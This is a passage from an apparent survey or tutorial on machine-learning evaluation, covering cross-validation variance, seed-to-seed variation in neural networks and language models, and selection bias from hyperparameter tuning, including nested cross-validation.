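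Bates and colleagues later proved that, for linear regression fitted by least squares with normally distributed noise, the cross-validation estimate is statistically independent of the fitted model's true error once the attributes of the training examples are fixed. The true error depends only on the fitted coefficients, while the cross-validation estimate depends only on the residuals, which are the gaps between the training outcomes and the model's fitted values. The coefficients and residuals are independent in this setting, which is a classical result.

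Suppose two researchers have the same attributes for 100 patients but measured the outcome independently. The first researcher could estimate her own model's true error equally well from either researcher's cross-validation result. Both estimates indicate how well the algorithm does on such data, but neither shows whether her particular model came out better or worse than usual.

Bates and colleagues confirmed in a simulation with 100 examples and 20 attributes that a cross-validation estimate is closer to the average error than to the error of the particular model being evaluated. They also proved that the estimate's correlation with that model's error approaches zero as the numbers of examples and attributes grow in proportion. The same holds for the bootstrap and for holdout followed by retraining on all the data, so switching to either method doesn't solve the problem.

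The proof does not cover classifiers, but it is consistent with the lack of correlation that Martin and Hirschberg found for decision trees. The difference between the model's error and the average error matters less when data are plentiful. If the number of attributes stays fixed as the dataset grows, this difference shrinks faster than the estimate's uncertainty.

### Testing cross-validation on itself

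Bates and colleagues also measured how often ordinary error bars miss the true error. They simulated 1,000 datasets, each with 90 examples and 1,000 attributes, only four of which affected the label, and used a form of logistic regression that sets most weights to zero. Error bars meant to miss the true error 10% of the time missed it 31% of the time.

The estimated variance was about 2.65 times too small, so the intervals were too narrow by a factor of about 1.6 (√2.65). This explains the whole failure, because a 90% interval should extend 1.645 standard errors to each side, but these extended only about 1.01, and a normal variable falls outside that range 31% of the time. The data had 11 attributes per example, which makes this a hard case, though a familiar one in genetics.

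Their remedy, nested cross-validation, applies cross-validation to problems where the answer can be checked. The researcher sets one fold aside, runs cross-validation on the remaining folds, and also trains a classifier on all of them. The score of this classifier on the fold set aside is a fresh measurement of what the inner cross-validation was trying to estimate. On average, the squared gap between the two has two parts:

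E[(inner − outer)²] = E[(inner − true)²] + E[(outer − true)²].

Here "inner" is the cross-validation estimate, "outer" is the score on the held-out fold, and "true" is the classifier's true error. The ordinary formula gives the last term, because the held-out fold was not used in training. Subtracting that term leaves the mean squared error of cross-validation, the quantity the researcher wants.

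The researcher repeats this for every fold and many random splits, then rescales the result because the inner runs had less data, and corrects it for bias. The square root of the corrected result is the standard error. The method doesn't contradict Bengio and Grandvalet's theorem, because it uses scores from many extra training runs. Bates and colleagues report approximately correct coverage in many examples where the ordinary intervals failed. *Confidence intervals for the Cox model test error from cross-validation* (2022) adapts the method to a model of survival times.

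These intervals are for the error of the model in hand, even though cross-validation estimates the average error more precisely. Bates and colleagues chose this target because the equation above let them estimate the squared error around it, and they knew of no similar equation for the average.

Cost is the main drawback. With ten folds, each pass takes up to 100 training runs, and the method needs many passes. *Fast Computation of Nested Cross-Validation for Penalized Regression* (2026) offers a shortcut for one family of algorithms. (Many researchers also use the name "nested cross-validation" for a method of choosing settings without inflating the final score, which has a different purpose.)

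### What stability can guarantee

Modern theory replaces Kohavi's requirement that deletions leave the predictions unchanged with a weaker one, that small changes to the data have small effects. Lei (2025), in *A Modern Theory of Cross-Validation through the Lens of Stability*, traces this approach to Bousquet and Elisseeff, who showed in 2002 that stability alone can guarantee a reliable estimate, however complicated the model.

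Under suitable stability conditions, the cross-validation estimate follows a normal distribution when the dataset is large. Lei brings together two theorems that centre this distribution on different quantities. Bayle and colleagues (2020) centre it on the average true accuracy of the k classifiers trained in that particular run, in which case the ordinary error bar is valid. Austern and Zhou centre it on the algorithm's average accuracy over all training sets of the same size, so the error bar must also include the variation from the training data.

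So Kohavi's formula can be right even when the k classifiers differ, provided the researcher wants to know their average accuracy. Researchers seldom want to know this, because they usually discard all k classifiers. Lei also states that the two targets coincide when no single training example has much effect on the accuracy of the resulting classifier.

Nachum and colleagues studied how inaccurate the estimate can be when nothing is known about the data source. They split its mean squared error into two main parts. One measures how much the loss changes when a fold is left out of the training set, and the other is the covariance between the folds. They proved that, for any algorithm that minimises the number of errors on its training set, some data source makes the mean squared error of k-fold cross-validation on n examples at least of order √k/n. With an independent test set of n examples,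 the mean squared error would be of order 1/n.

The algorithm that always predicts the most common label shows where the extra error comes from. Suppose the labels of 100 examples are coin flips, so any prediction has a true accuracy of 50%. If the labels split exactly 50–50, which happens 8% of the time, holding out one example leaves the other label in the majority, so the algorithm gets every held-out example wrong and the leave-one-out estimate is 0%. Otherwise the estimate is the share of the more common label, typically a few points above 50%. The root-mean-square error of the estimate is 15 points, compared with 5 for an independent test set of 100.

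With 10,000 examples, exact ties are ten times rarer and the error of leave-one-out falls to 4.5 points, compared with 0.5 for an independent test set. A hundredfold increase in data therefore reduces the leave-one-out error by a factor of about 3.3, instead of 10. This agrees with the bound on the mean squared error, which is of order 1/√n when k = n. With three folds, the mean squared error for this algorithm is of the ideal order, 1/n.

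Nachum and colleagues contrast it with an algorithm that learns linear functions. That algorithm's loss changes a lot when examples are missing, so using as many folds as possible is best. They conclude that no number of folds is best for every algorithm. However, their bounds describe the worst data source, and a researcher's own problem may be much easier.

### Sampling variance and split noise

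O'Connell and Speiser (2026), in *A Theory of Cross-Validation Variance*, derive an exact formula for the variance at any sample size. They start from the fact that each example affects the estimate twice, once when it is tested and again through the classifiers it helps to train. For k-fold cross-validation, the leading part of the variance is

(V + T + 2C)/n.

V is the variance in how difficult the examples are to predict. T measures how much individual training examples differ in their effect on the classifier's expected performance. C is the covariance between an example's difficulty and its effect as a training example. For stable algorithms, the ordinary error bar estimates V/n and leaves out T + 2C.

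The ordinary standard error omits T + 2C, which can be large. O'Connell and Speiser simulated a method that predicts by averaging over nearby examples, and scored its predicted probabilities by their squared error. T + 2C made up 45% of the leading variance, so the ordinary standard error would be about a quarter too small. It can also be too large, because C can be negative.

T and C disappear from the leading part if the algorithm minimises the same smooth loss that the researcher reports, as when logistic regression is scored by its own training loss. They need not disappear for a neural network trained on squared error and scored by accuracy.

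O'Connell and Speiser also divide the variance by its source. Sampling variance comes from which examples the researcher happened to collect, and split noise from how they were dealt into folds. The ten tumours gave estimates of 60%, 70% or 80% depending on the deal, and that variation is split noise. With R repetitions of k-fold cross-validation,

variance = sampling variance + (split noise of one deal)/R.

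The spread of results across 20 repetitions of ten-fold cross-validation measures only the noise from how the data are split, which is usually the smaller part of the estimate's uncertainty.

For a given training-set size, every method has the same sampling variance. K-fold cross-validation has little split noise because no example is used for training or testing more often than any other. Repeated random holdout and the bootstrap leave this to chance, so they need many training runs to reach the same precision.

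### Does overlap make leave-one-out more variable?

A common textbook argument is that leave-one-out has high variance because its training sets are almost identical, so its errors are highly correlated and averaging them reduces the variance only a little. Kohavi also described its variance as high, citing Efron's 1983 simulations.

O'Connell and Speiser call the overlap argument misleading. When training sets are larger, two classifiers share more examples, but each shared example has less influence. The table shows both effects for 100 examples, with the covariances caused by shared training examples given as multiples of T.

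| Folds | Training examples | Shared by classifiers from different folds | Covariance within a fold | Covariance between folds | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50 | 0 | 0.0200 | 0 | about 0.01 |
| 10 | 90 | 80 | 0.0111 | 0.0099 | about 0.01 |
| 100 | 99 | 98 | none | 0.0100 | about 0.01 |

With two folds, the classifiers share no training examples, but the 50 scores in each fold come from one classifier and are strongly correlated. With 100 folds, all pairs of scores are correlated, but more weakly. Neither the sum of these correlations nor the part that depends on C changes much. The leading term of the variance therefore does not depend on k, provided that the effects of single examples stabilize as the training set grows and their joint effects are small. This extends Kohavi's corollary to algorithms whose predictions change between folds.

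The smaller terms do depend on k. Leave-one-out has no split noise, because there is only one way to divide the examples into folds of one, so its variance is the sampling variance for training sets of n − 1. If sampling variance doesn't rise with training-set size, no other number of folds can give a lower variance. In the simulation with 250 examples, the variance of both squared-error scores fell steadily from two folds to five, ten and leave-one-out. The area under the ROC curve is an exception, because ordinary k-fold cross-validation compares patients only within the same fold, so more folds mean fewer comparisons.

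### Trees, nearest neighbours and small networks

The variance in Kohavi's 1990s experiments was high at two folds because split noise is greatest there. O'Connell and Speiser's simplest example is an algorithm that predicts the training average for every new case. For this algorithm, their formula gives two-fold cross-validation about 18 times as much split noise as ten-fold. Small training sets can also increase the sampling variance.

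Kohavi found that leave-one-out had high variance only with C4.5, a decision-tree algorithm. The variance did not increase with Naive Bayes, as one would expect from an algorithm based on averages and proportions. The C4.5 results are rough evidence that the theory's conditions can fail.

Efron and Tibshirani's nearest-neighbour simulations are clearer. With 20 examples, leave-one-out had a higher root-mean-square error than repeated five-fold cross-validation, although both were almost unbiased, so the difference must come mainly from variance. Sampling variance must therefore have been higher with the 19 training examples used in leave-one-out than with the 16 used in five-fold. O'Connell and Speiser call such an increase counterintuitive for a well-behaved algorithm. The nearest-neighbour rule is not well behaved in this sense, since each prediction depends on a single training example.

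The overlap argument is therefore a poor reason to avoid leave-one-out, though the warning against it is sound for some unstable algorithms on small datasets. For a stable algorithm scored by average error, leave-one-out should be at least as precise as ten-fold cross-validation, and its main drawback is computing time.

A decision tree can violate the condition on joint effects. Suppose two attributes are almost equally good for the tree's first question. Replacing one patient may then change that question and everything below it, but only because the other patients made the choice so close. The leading formula is accurate only when such joint effects contribute little. The exact formula still holds, but the terms that depend on k may no longer be small. O'Connell and Speiser's main simulation used a smooth averaging method, so its close agreement with their predictions is weak evidence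 that the predictions hold for trees.

A small neural network can have the same problem if a few examples determine which solution training settles on. Bates and colleagues caution that stability may fail when the sample is small or there are many attributes, and it is likely to fail for a network trained on 214 glass splinters. Networks, unlike C4.5 and Naive Bayes, also start from random weights. The theory assumes that the researcher either fixes an algorithm's random choices or averages over them, so its variance covers only the data and the splits. If each fold starts from new random weights, they add variation that none of these formulas includes.

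## Variation caused by random starting weights

A researcher can measure the effect of random starting weights by training the same network many times on the same data, changing only the seed. The scores usually differ, sometimes by more than the improvement the researcher hopes to show.

### Why training ends in different places

Training moves the weights downhill on an error surface, which gives the training error for every possible setting of the weights. Some simple models have an error surface with a single lowest point, and every run ends there. Jordan (2023), in *On the Variance of Neural Network Training*, repeatedly trained a regularised linear model of this kind on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten categories. Its accuracy had a standard deviation of less than 0.01 points across runs.

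A neural network's error surface can have many low points, or local minima, and their number may grow exponentially with the number of weights. Backpropagation usually guarantees only that training reaches one of them, which may be much worse than the best. The starting weights influence which one it reaches, as does the order of the examples if the weights change after each example or small batch.

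Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues (2025), in *The Butterfly Effect*, tested how small a change can send two otherwise identical networks to different minima. They copied a partly trained network, altered the copy slightly, and trained both on the same examples in the same order. Early in training, altering a single weight was reliably enough. They checked this by measuring the error along the straight line between the two final sets of weights, where a rise in the middle means that the networks are in different minima. The same alteration later in training did not have this effect, and networks already trained on another task were far more stable.

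The effects of random starting weights and random data order do not simply add up, because small differences in either are enough to change the result of training. *Pre-training under infinite compute* measured both effects on language models with 300 million weights, training five models for each setting. The standard deviation of the final loss was 0.0076 when only the starting weights varied, 0.0072 when only the data order varied, and 0.0082 when both varied. If the effects were independent, the last figure would have been about 0.0105. Five runs give only a rough estimate of the standard deviation, but either choice alone seems to produce most of the variation.

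### Separating seeds from data

Starting weights and the choice of training data are separate items in Dietterich's list of sources of variation. A researcher can isolate the effect of the seed by keeping the training and test sets fixed. Isolating the effect of the data is harder. Keeping the seed fixed while changing the training set is not enough, because the changed examples can also send training to a different minimum. It is better to train with several seeds on each training set and use the law of total variance:

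total variance = variance between the training sets' averages + average variance between seeds on one training set.

Ordinary cross-validation mixes variation caused by the starting weights with variation caused by the data. If each fold starts from new random weights and one scores 90% while another scores 84%, the difference may come from a better training set, luckier starting weights or an easier test fold. Training several networks per fold, each from different starting weights, would separate the effect of the weights.

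Averaging over folds also hides how much the final network's accuracy depends on the seed. Suppose that starting weights alone give a network's true accuracy a standard deviation of 3 points. In the average of ten folds with independent seeds, they contribute a standard deviation of only 3/√10 ≈ 0.95 points. The network that goes into use has one set of starting weights, so the standard deviation of its accuracy is still 3 points.

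### Hundreds of trials in 1997

By the mid-1990s, careful authors trained a network several times and reported the mean and standard deviation. Lawrence, Back and colleagues (1997), in *On the Distribution of Performance from Multiple Neural Network Trials*, ran enough trials to see features of the distribution of results that the mean and standard deviation don't capture.

The first task was to distinguish nasal from oral vowels, with 3,600 training and 1,800 test examples. Over 200 trials, the test error ranged from 17.2% to 22.2%. The mean was 19.2% but the median was 18.4%, because most runs did fairly well and a minority did much worse.

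The second task was to predict the next value of the Mackey-Glass series, a chaotic sequence from a model of blood-cell production. Lawrence and colleagues ran 100 trials for each of five network designs. One was a plain network, and the other four had filters on their first-layer connections. FIR filters combine current and earlier inputs, and IIR filters also use their own earlier outputs. Some versions had a multiplier, or gain, on each filter, which changes the network's error surface but not what it can represent. The table gives the squared test error relative to the variance of the series, in thousandths.

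| Network | Mean | Median | Standard deviation | Best run | Worst run |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 1.89 | 1.90 | 0.08 | 1.71 | 2.09 |
| FIR, no gains | 2.02 | 2.00 | 0.12 | 1.80 | 2.68 |
| FIR, gains | 72.6 | 68.8 | 53.3 | 2.41 | 170 |
| IIR, no gains | 172 | 159 | 53.6 | 130 | 408 |
| IIR, gains | 74.3 | 8.20 | 98.0 | 1.36 | 514 |

Only the plain network's results were close to a normal distribution. The two designs with gains have similar mean errors, but the IIR design's median error is about eight times lower than the FIR design's. A reader who saw only the means and standard deviations would prefer FIR, because its standard deviation is smaller. The IIR design's mean minus one standard deviation is negative, which is impossible for a squared error. Among all five designs, IIR with gains ranks fourth by mean, third by median and first by best run.

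For the third task, Lawrence and colleagues generated the data from a network with random weights, with larger weights making the function more complex. They ran 100 trials at each of four levels of complexity. On the smoother functions most runs did well and a few did badly, while on the more complex ones a larger share did relatively badly. At the highest level the test errors formed three clusters, so an average would describe them poorly.

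### Mean, median or best run

Lawrence and colleagues recommended plotting the full distribution and reporting the median, quartiles, minimum and maximum alongside the mean and standard deviation. A box plot draws a box between the quartiles, which enclose the middle half of the results, with a line at the median and whiskers out to the extremes. It shows skew but can hide separate clusters, as it did with the three clusters in the third task. Authors may leave a few failed runs out of the averages if they report the percentage that failed. They should also state the number of runs. A box plot of only five runs shows all five results.

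An example with invented numbers shows how much the choice of summary matters. Each algorithm has ten runs, and the scores are percentages of correct answers:

- **Algorithm A:** 82, 84, 86, 87, 88, 88, 89, 90, 92, 94
- **Algorithm B:** 52, 91, 91, 92, 92, 92, 92, 92, 93, 93

| Summary | A | B | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 88 | 88 | tie |
| Median | 88 | 92 | B by 4 points |
| Best run | 94 | 93 | A by 1 point |
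| Worst run | 82 | 52 | A by 30 points |
| Standard deviation | 3.6 | 12.7 | A is steadier |

B fails to converge in one of ten runs, and its scores in the other nine lie between 91 and 93. A reader who sees only the summary "88 ± 12.7" could wrongly conclude that the scores are scattered between about 75 and 101.

The right summary depends on how people will use the algorithm. A researcher who checks a trained network before using it can discard a failed run and start again, so B is the better choice and its failures only waste time. Dietterich's mail program retrains itself and nobody checks the result, so B would leave a tenth of users with a nearly useless filter. The mean is the right summary in this case because it includes those failures, which bring B's average down to that of the other algorithm. The best run's score is the least useful summary because it tends to rise with the number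 of runs and is optimistic, since it was selected for being the highest.

Few researchers would notice B's problem. If its true failure rate is 10%, a researcher who does three runs will see no failures 73% of the time (0.9³) and report a mean of about 92. A researcher would need 29 runs to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure.

### Lucky seeds and better networks

A network that scores a point higher than one trained from another seed may be hardly any better. Jordan trained an image classifier on CIFAR-10 60,000 times with the same settings. The best run beat the worst by 1.4 points, and the standard deviation was 0.15 points. But when he split the test images into two halves, the quarter of runs that did best on the first half were only 0.02 points above average on the second. He estimated that the networks' true accuracies had a standard deviation of 0.033 points. The networks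 were almost equally good but made their mistakes on different images, and some happened to make fewer on the test set.

For two classes, a short argument predicts the size of this effect. Suppose that a share q of the networks assign an example to class 1, and that among all examples with this share, a fraction q really belong to class 1. The average error on these examples is q(1 − q) + (1 − q)q = 2q(1 − q). Between seeds, the right-or-wrong score on one example has variance q(1 − q), which is half the error. If the networks' mistakes on different examples are independent, then for h test examples

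variance between seeds ≈ error rate/(2h).

With 10% error and 1,000 test examples, the standard deviation is 0.7 percentage points even though the networks are equally good. Jordan checked the formula on 511 two-class versions of CIFAR-10, and it predicted the observed variation very closely.

This result does not hold for every kind of training. When Jordan stopped after four passes through the data instead of 64, the true accuracies had a standard deviation of 0.52 points. When he fine-tuned BERT, a pre-trained language model, to recognise paraphrases, the standard deviation was 2.08 points for the large version and 0.21 for the smaller one. Differences between seeds were also larger on test images unlike the training images, such as sketches.

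*Equivalence testing and run-count design for stochastic machine-learning experiments* (Knopov and Shvai, 2026) separates the variance of one run's score into the variance of true performance between seeds and the noise from the test examples. A larger test set reduces only the noise, so reducing the effect of the seeds requires more runs.

### Starting weights, data and tuning compared

Bouthillier, Delaunay and colleagues (2021), in *Accounting for Variance in Machine Learning Benchmarks*, compared the sources of variation on five tasks, including image classification, sentiment analysis and predicting how protein fragments bind. They varied one source at a time, with 200 runs for each, and used bootstrap samples to vary the data.

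In experiments by Bouthillier and colleagues, the choice of data caused the most variance. Much of that variance matched the binomial formula for a finite test set. Starting weights generally caused less than half as much variance as the data, about the same as the order of the examples. Bouthillier and colleagues also repeated the automatic search for good settings 20 times with each of several search methods. On average, the choice of settings added about as much variance as the starting weights.

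Varying only the starting weights is therefore a poor way to use a limited number of runs. If every run has the same data split and settings, the runs share whatever luck these bring. With a variance v for each run and a correlation ρ between runs, the average of k runs has variance

v/k + ((k − 1)/k)·ρv,

which never falls below ρv, however many runs the researcher adds. Even on the most favourable task, averaging many runs with different starting weights was only about as precise as averaging two runs in which everything varied. Varying the data split and all the other random choices in training, but tuning only once, did much better on most tasks. A hundred such runs took 21 hours, compared with 1,070 hours when each run had its own tuning.

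Unlike Lawrence and colleagues, Bouthillier and colleagues found that a normal curve described the variation well. Neural network results are therefore not always skewed, and a researcher has to look at the distribution to see whether they are.

### Seeds in large models

Large language models are pre-trained on a huge body of text and then fine-tuned for particular uses. Researchers rarely repeat either stage because of the cost, but several recent studies have measured how much the results vary between runs.

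The variation is sometimes small. *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* (2026) pre-trained a model with 3 billion weights from three seeds and reported average benchmark scores of 54.3, 54.0 and 54.5. In *Correctness vs Efficiency* (2026), which used reinforcement learning to improve models' programming, the standard deviation across three seeds was about 0.7 to 1.0 points for models with 7 billion weights and 0.2 to 0.5 points for models with 32 billion.

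Large models can also vary with the seed. Kirouane and Petrocheilos (2026), in *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, fine-tuned a model with about 35 billion weights to reason in Greek. Three runs that differed only in the seed scored 76.2%, 68.7% and 76.4%. In the low run, 41% of answers lacked the final line that the scoring program looked for, compared with 10% and 3% in the others. The 7.7-point gap was larger than any effect of data or training method they had measured, and it invalidated five conclusions they had already written down.

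They calculated that detecting their largest effect, 6.3 points, would take about 11 runs per method, and detecting an effect of 3.2 points about 40. Both figures assume a standard deviation of 4.4 points, but that estimate comes from three runs, which are compatible with a true value anywhere from 2.3 to 27.7 points. The calculation also assumes that scores are normally distributed, but their variation looks more like the result of an occasional failed run, as in algorithm B.

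In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) found such a pattern with many more runs. They replaced the top layers of a language model with random weights 80 times and continued training each version on news text mixed with multiple-choice questions. When questions made up 10% of the mixture, the models with 0.5 billion weights formed two clusters. Models in one cluster scored close to 0% because they never learned the answer format, and those in the other scored at least 25%, the score expected from guessing. All the models with 1.5 billion weights learned the format. A graph with one run at each size could therefore show a sudden jump in ability even though the probability of success changes gradually.

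The reported variation may also be incomplete. *Late-Layer Fusion is Enough* (2026) calls its standard deviations a lower bound because, through a programming oversight, the seed changed the starting weights but not the order of the examples. Repeating only the fine-tuning also leaves out variation from pre-training, so *Pruning DNA Sequence* (2026) measured the variation from each stage separately.

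### When a run is too costly to repeat

A researcher who can do only one full training run can still use its checkpoints, the versions of the model saved during training, to identify noisy benchmarks. For *Signal and Noise* (2025), Heineman, Hofmann and colleagues trained 20 language models with 1 billion weights, ten with different starting weights and ten with different data orders. Benchmarks whose scores varied more between seeds also tended to have scores that varied more between the last checkpoints of a single run (R² = 0.82 for starting weights and 0.86 for data order). Checkpoints cannot show whether another seed would have failed, because they all come from the same run.

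Heineman and colleagues also reduced the noise by averaging the scores of the last few checkpoints, and by measuring the probability a model gives to the correct answer instead of counting correct answers. With these changes, results from small models better predicted which training data would work best for larger ones. But a smoother measure does not remove real failures. Zhao and colleagues still found two clusters when they measured the loss.

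Another option is to repeat only the closest comparison. *What Makes an Efficient VLA?* (2026) compared many designs for robot-control models with one run each, then retrained one close pair with five seeds. Each design's scores had a standard deviation of more than a point, but one design scored 0.5 to 1.7 points higher than the other with every seed. The two designs' scores had a correlation of about 0.98, so comparing them seed by seed removed most of the noise. Such a comparison works only if the shared seed affects both methods similarly, for instance by giving them the same data order. Zhao and colleagues note that the same seed produces unrelated starting weights in models of different sizes.

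If repeated runs of a similar model exist, their standard deviation σ gives a rough threshold for attributing a difference between two single runs to the methods. That difference has a standard deviation of √2·σ, so it should exceed 1.96 × √2·σ ≈ 2.77σ, or 3.3 points when σ is 1.2 points. *Fairness Beyond a Single Run* (2026) applies this rule to speech models and warns that σ needs to be estimated separately for each setting, since the number of runs required more than doubled between two amounts of training data.

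A researcher who has not estimated the spread across starting weights can limit the claim to the trained model, which is all the users of Dietterich's blood-cell instrument need. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a guide to reinforcement learning for language models, similarly accepts results from a single seed for measurements such as speed, where repeated measurements within the run can bound the error, but not for gains from training.

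## Tuning, selection bias and unequal effort

Before training a neural network, a researcher has to choose settings such as the number of hidden units and the learning rate, which controls how far the weights move at each step. Most researchers try several settings and keep the one with the highest score. That score overstates the network's performance if the researcher also reports it as the result. In a comparison, a rival algorithm also looks worse than it is if nobody tunes it as carefully.

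### The best of twenty equal settings

Suppose a researcher tries 20 settings that all produce classifiers with a true accuracy of 90%, scores each on its own test set of 1,000 examples, and reports the highest score. Each score has a standard error of 0.95 percentage points, so some come out above 90% and some below, and the reported score overstates the true accuracy.

If each score has probability p of falling below some level, all 20 fall below it with probability p²⁰, which is one half when p is 0.966. A normal variable has a 96.6% chance of being less than 1.82 standard errors above its mean, so half the time the best of the 20 scores is more than 1.82 standard errors too high. The average excess is slightly larger, at 1.87 standard errors or about 1.8 points, so the researcher reports about 91.8%. The same setting would score about 90% on a new test set.

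This inflation is selection bias, which arises because the researcher used the score to choose what to report. Varma and Simon (2006) argue in *Bias in error estimation when using cross-validation for model selection* that it is hard to avoid. If each estimate is as likely to be too high as too low, the probability that at least one of K equally good settings looks better than it really is equals 1 − (1/2)ᴷ, or 99.9999% for 20 settings.

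Both calculations assume that the errors in the scores are independent. But researchers usually score every setting on the same test set, so the errors are correlated, because examples that are hard for one classifier tend to be hard for the others. If two classifiers each misclassify 10% of the examples, and 8.2% of the examples are misclassified by both, the correlation is (0.082 − 0.01)/0.09 = 0.8.

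Each score's error can be treated as the sum of a shared part, which accounts for a fraction ρ of the variance, and a separate part. An easy test set raises all 20 scores together, so the shared part does not affect which setting wins, and it averages to zero over many test sets. Only the separate parts cause the inflation, and their standard deviation is √(1 − ρ) times that of the full error. The table gives the average inflation in points for a standard error of 0.95.

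| Settings tried | Independent test sets | Shared test set, ρ = 0.5 | Shared test set, ρ = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| 5 | 1.1 | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| 20 | 1.8 | 1.3 | 0.8 |
| 100 | 2.4 | 1.7 | 1.1 |

Real settings are seldom equally good. When one is much better than the rest, luck has less effect on which is selected, so the inflation is smaller than in the table. The inflation is largest when all the settings are equally good and tuning brings no real improvement.

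### How common the fault was

In 1995 Prechelt wrote that two errors most commonly invalidate benchmark results. One was testing an algorithm on artificial problems built to match the kind of solution it produces. The other was using the test set to adjust the network's size or its weight decay, a penalty that keeps the weights small. He recommended using a separate validation set for these adjustments.

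According to Salzberg, Arthur Flexer's 1996 survey found that only 3 of 43 experimental papers in leading neural network journals used a separate dataset for tuning. In the other 40, the researchers either adjusted their settings after using the test set or did not explain how they had chosen them. Salzberg doesn't say how many papers fell into each group, so we can't conclude that 93% involved tuning on the test set, but readers of those 40 papers had no way to rule it out.

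Readers could not have corrected the inflated scores themselves, because the size of the inflation depends on how many settings the researcher tried. Salzberg argued that every adjustment should count as a separate experiment, with a stricter threshold for statistical significance, but he noted that few if any experimenters counted their adjustments.

The fault persisted after the 1990s. *A Metric Learning Reality Check* (Musgrave et al., 2020) reports it in papers on metric learning, which trains networks to place similar items close together. Lones still warns research students against it in *How to avoid machine learning pitfalls* (2021). He advises them to set some data aside at the start of a project, avoid looking at them closely, and use them only once, at the end, to test a single model.

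### Tuning inside each training fold

With a few hundred examples, a separate validation set and test set leave little to train on. Salzberg's solution is to tune inside cross-validation:

1. Divide the dataset into k folds, usually ten, and hold one out.
2. Divide the remaining examples into a training part and a tuning part. Train with each candidate setting on the training part and score it on the tuning part.
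3. Take the best setting and retrain on both parts together.
4. Test the resulting classifier on the fold held out in step 1.
5. Repeat for the other folds and average the k test scores.

The researcher doesn't use the held-out fold to choose the setting it tests, so she can try as many settings as she likes without inflating the final score. Most researchers now replace the single split in step 2 with an inner cross-validation and call the whole procedure nested cross-validation. Stone described it in 1974 as a "two-deep" analysis.

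Tuning may select different settings in different folds, so the final average estimates the accuracy of the whole procedure of tuning and then training, not of any one setting. To produce the classifier that will be used, the researcher runs the same procedure once more on all the data.

The drawback of nested cross-validation is its computing time. With ten outer folds, ten inner folds and 20 settings, each outer fold needs 10 × 20 runs for tuning and one more to retrain the classifier, so the ten outer folds need 2,010 runs. Tuning and training the final classifier takes another 201, for a total of 2,211. The common shortcut is to run ordinary cross-validation for each of the 20 settings, report the best result and train the final classifier with that setting. This takes only 201 runs, an eleventh as many. Salzberg's single split is a compromise that takes 210 runs plus those for the final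 classifier, but it chooses settings less reliably because it scores each one only once, on a small tuning set. If a neural network needs five random starts per setting, all these figures are five times as large.

Bernau, Augustin and Boulesteix developed an alternative that they describe as a smooth version of nested cross-validation. It estimates the tuned classifier's error as a weighted average of the errors for all the settings, so the estimate always lies between the lowest and highest of those errors. They also suggest such corrections when a researcher tries several classification methods on one dataset and reports the best, since this inflates the score in the same way.

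### How much the shortcut inflates the score

Varma and Simon measured the bias on small simulated datasets with no real difference between the classes, where it should be large. Each dataset had 40 patients in two equal classes, with 6,000 gene measurements per patient, and every classifier had a true accuracy of 50%. They tuned two kinds of classifier by cross-validation and compared the best cross-validation score with the accuracy on 20,000 new patients.

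The first kind, shrunken centroids, assigns a patient to the class with the closer average profile and has one setting, which controls how many genes it uses. Its best score averaged 62.2%. The second, a support vector machine with two settings, averaged 58.3%. In more than a fifth of the datasets, the score was over 20 points too high. The average excess of 12.2 points for shrunken centroids is about what one would get by picking the best of ten independent scores, each based on 40 test examples. Varma and Simon tried many more than ten values, but their scores were correlated because neighbouring values produce similar classifiers.

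Nested cross-validation removed the optimism. For shrunken centroids it gave an average accuracy of 45.8%, slightly below the true value of 50%. Varma and Simon attributed this to training on 39 patients instead of 40, but that cannot be the reason, because a classifier for these data is right half the time whatever the size of its training set. A more likely cause is the leave-one-out fault that Austin and colleagues described, since the outer loop left out one patient at a time.

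Salzberg describes a similar check for real data, which Cohen and Jensen discussed in 1997. The researcher replaces the labels with random ones and repeats the entire procedure, including the tuning. Any accuracy above chance must then come from the procedure, and the size of that excess indicates how far to adjust the original result.

The bias is smaller on more ordinary problems. In *On Over-fitting in Model Selection and Subsequent Selection Bias in Performance Evaluation*, Cawley and Talbot (2010) tested kernel ridge regression, a classifier with only two settings, on 13 benchmark datasets. They either tuned the settings once on all the data and kept them fixed during ten-fold cross-validation, or tuned them separately inside each fold. Tuning on all the data gave a higher estimated accuracy on every dataset, by 0.02 to 1.19 percentage points, with a median of 0.2.

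A bias of a fifth of a point matters because the algorithms that researchers compare often differ by no more than that. The largest bias, 1.19 points, occurred on a breast cancer dataset where the three kinds of classifier that Cawley and Talbot had tested with proper tuning differed by only 0.22 points.

### A winner created by the protocol

Cawley and Talbot tested whether the bias cancels when every algorithm gets the same treatment, using a protocol that many papers had used on the same benchmarks. Each dataset came with 100 ready-made splits into training and test data (20 for the two larger ones). Researchers tuned their classifiers on the first five splits, then used the median value of each setting for all the splits. The protocol dated from a time when tuning on every split took too long.

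With separate tuning on every split, the three classifiers were practically tied, with average ranks of 1.92, 2.00 and 2.08 over the 13 datasets. When Cawley and Talbot used the median protocol for kernel ridge regression alone, its average rank improved to 1.23, significantly better than the other two, even though the algorithm had not changed. A researcher who copies other methods' scores from papers with a stricter protocol can produce this kind of advantage without noticing.

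Using the median protocol for all the classifiers did not solve the problem, because its bias was significantly larger for kernel ridge regression than for one of the other classifiers on five of the 13 datasets. In a further experiment, Cawley and Talbot made the tuning of kernel ridge regression less reliable. With proper evaluation, kernel ridge regression ranked worse, as it should, but the median protocol hid the decline and so favoured the least reliable way of tuning the most.

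Reusing test examples caused only part of this bias. Some remained in a simulation that never used test examples for tuning, because the median of five tuned settings is usually better than the result of tuning once. Someone with a single dataset can only tune once, so a fair evaluation has to tune the same way that user would.

Tuning can also make the classifier itself worse. Cawley and Talbot compared kernel ridge regression with a more flexible version that has a separate setting for each attribute. The simpler version is a special case of the flexible one, so with perfect tuning the flexible one could never do worse. On a heart disease dataset with 13 attributes, the flexible version did better on the cross-validation measure used for tuning, but its test error was 22.8%, compared with 16.7% for the simpler version. With so many settings to adjust, the tuning had fitted random variation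 in the training data.

### Unequal effort, and Duin's doubt

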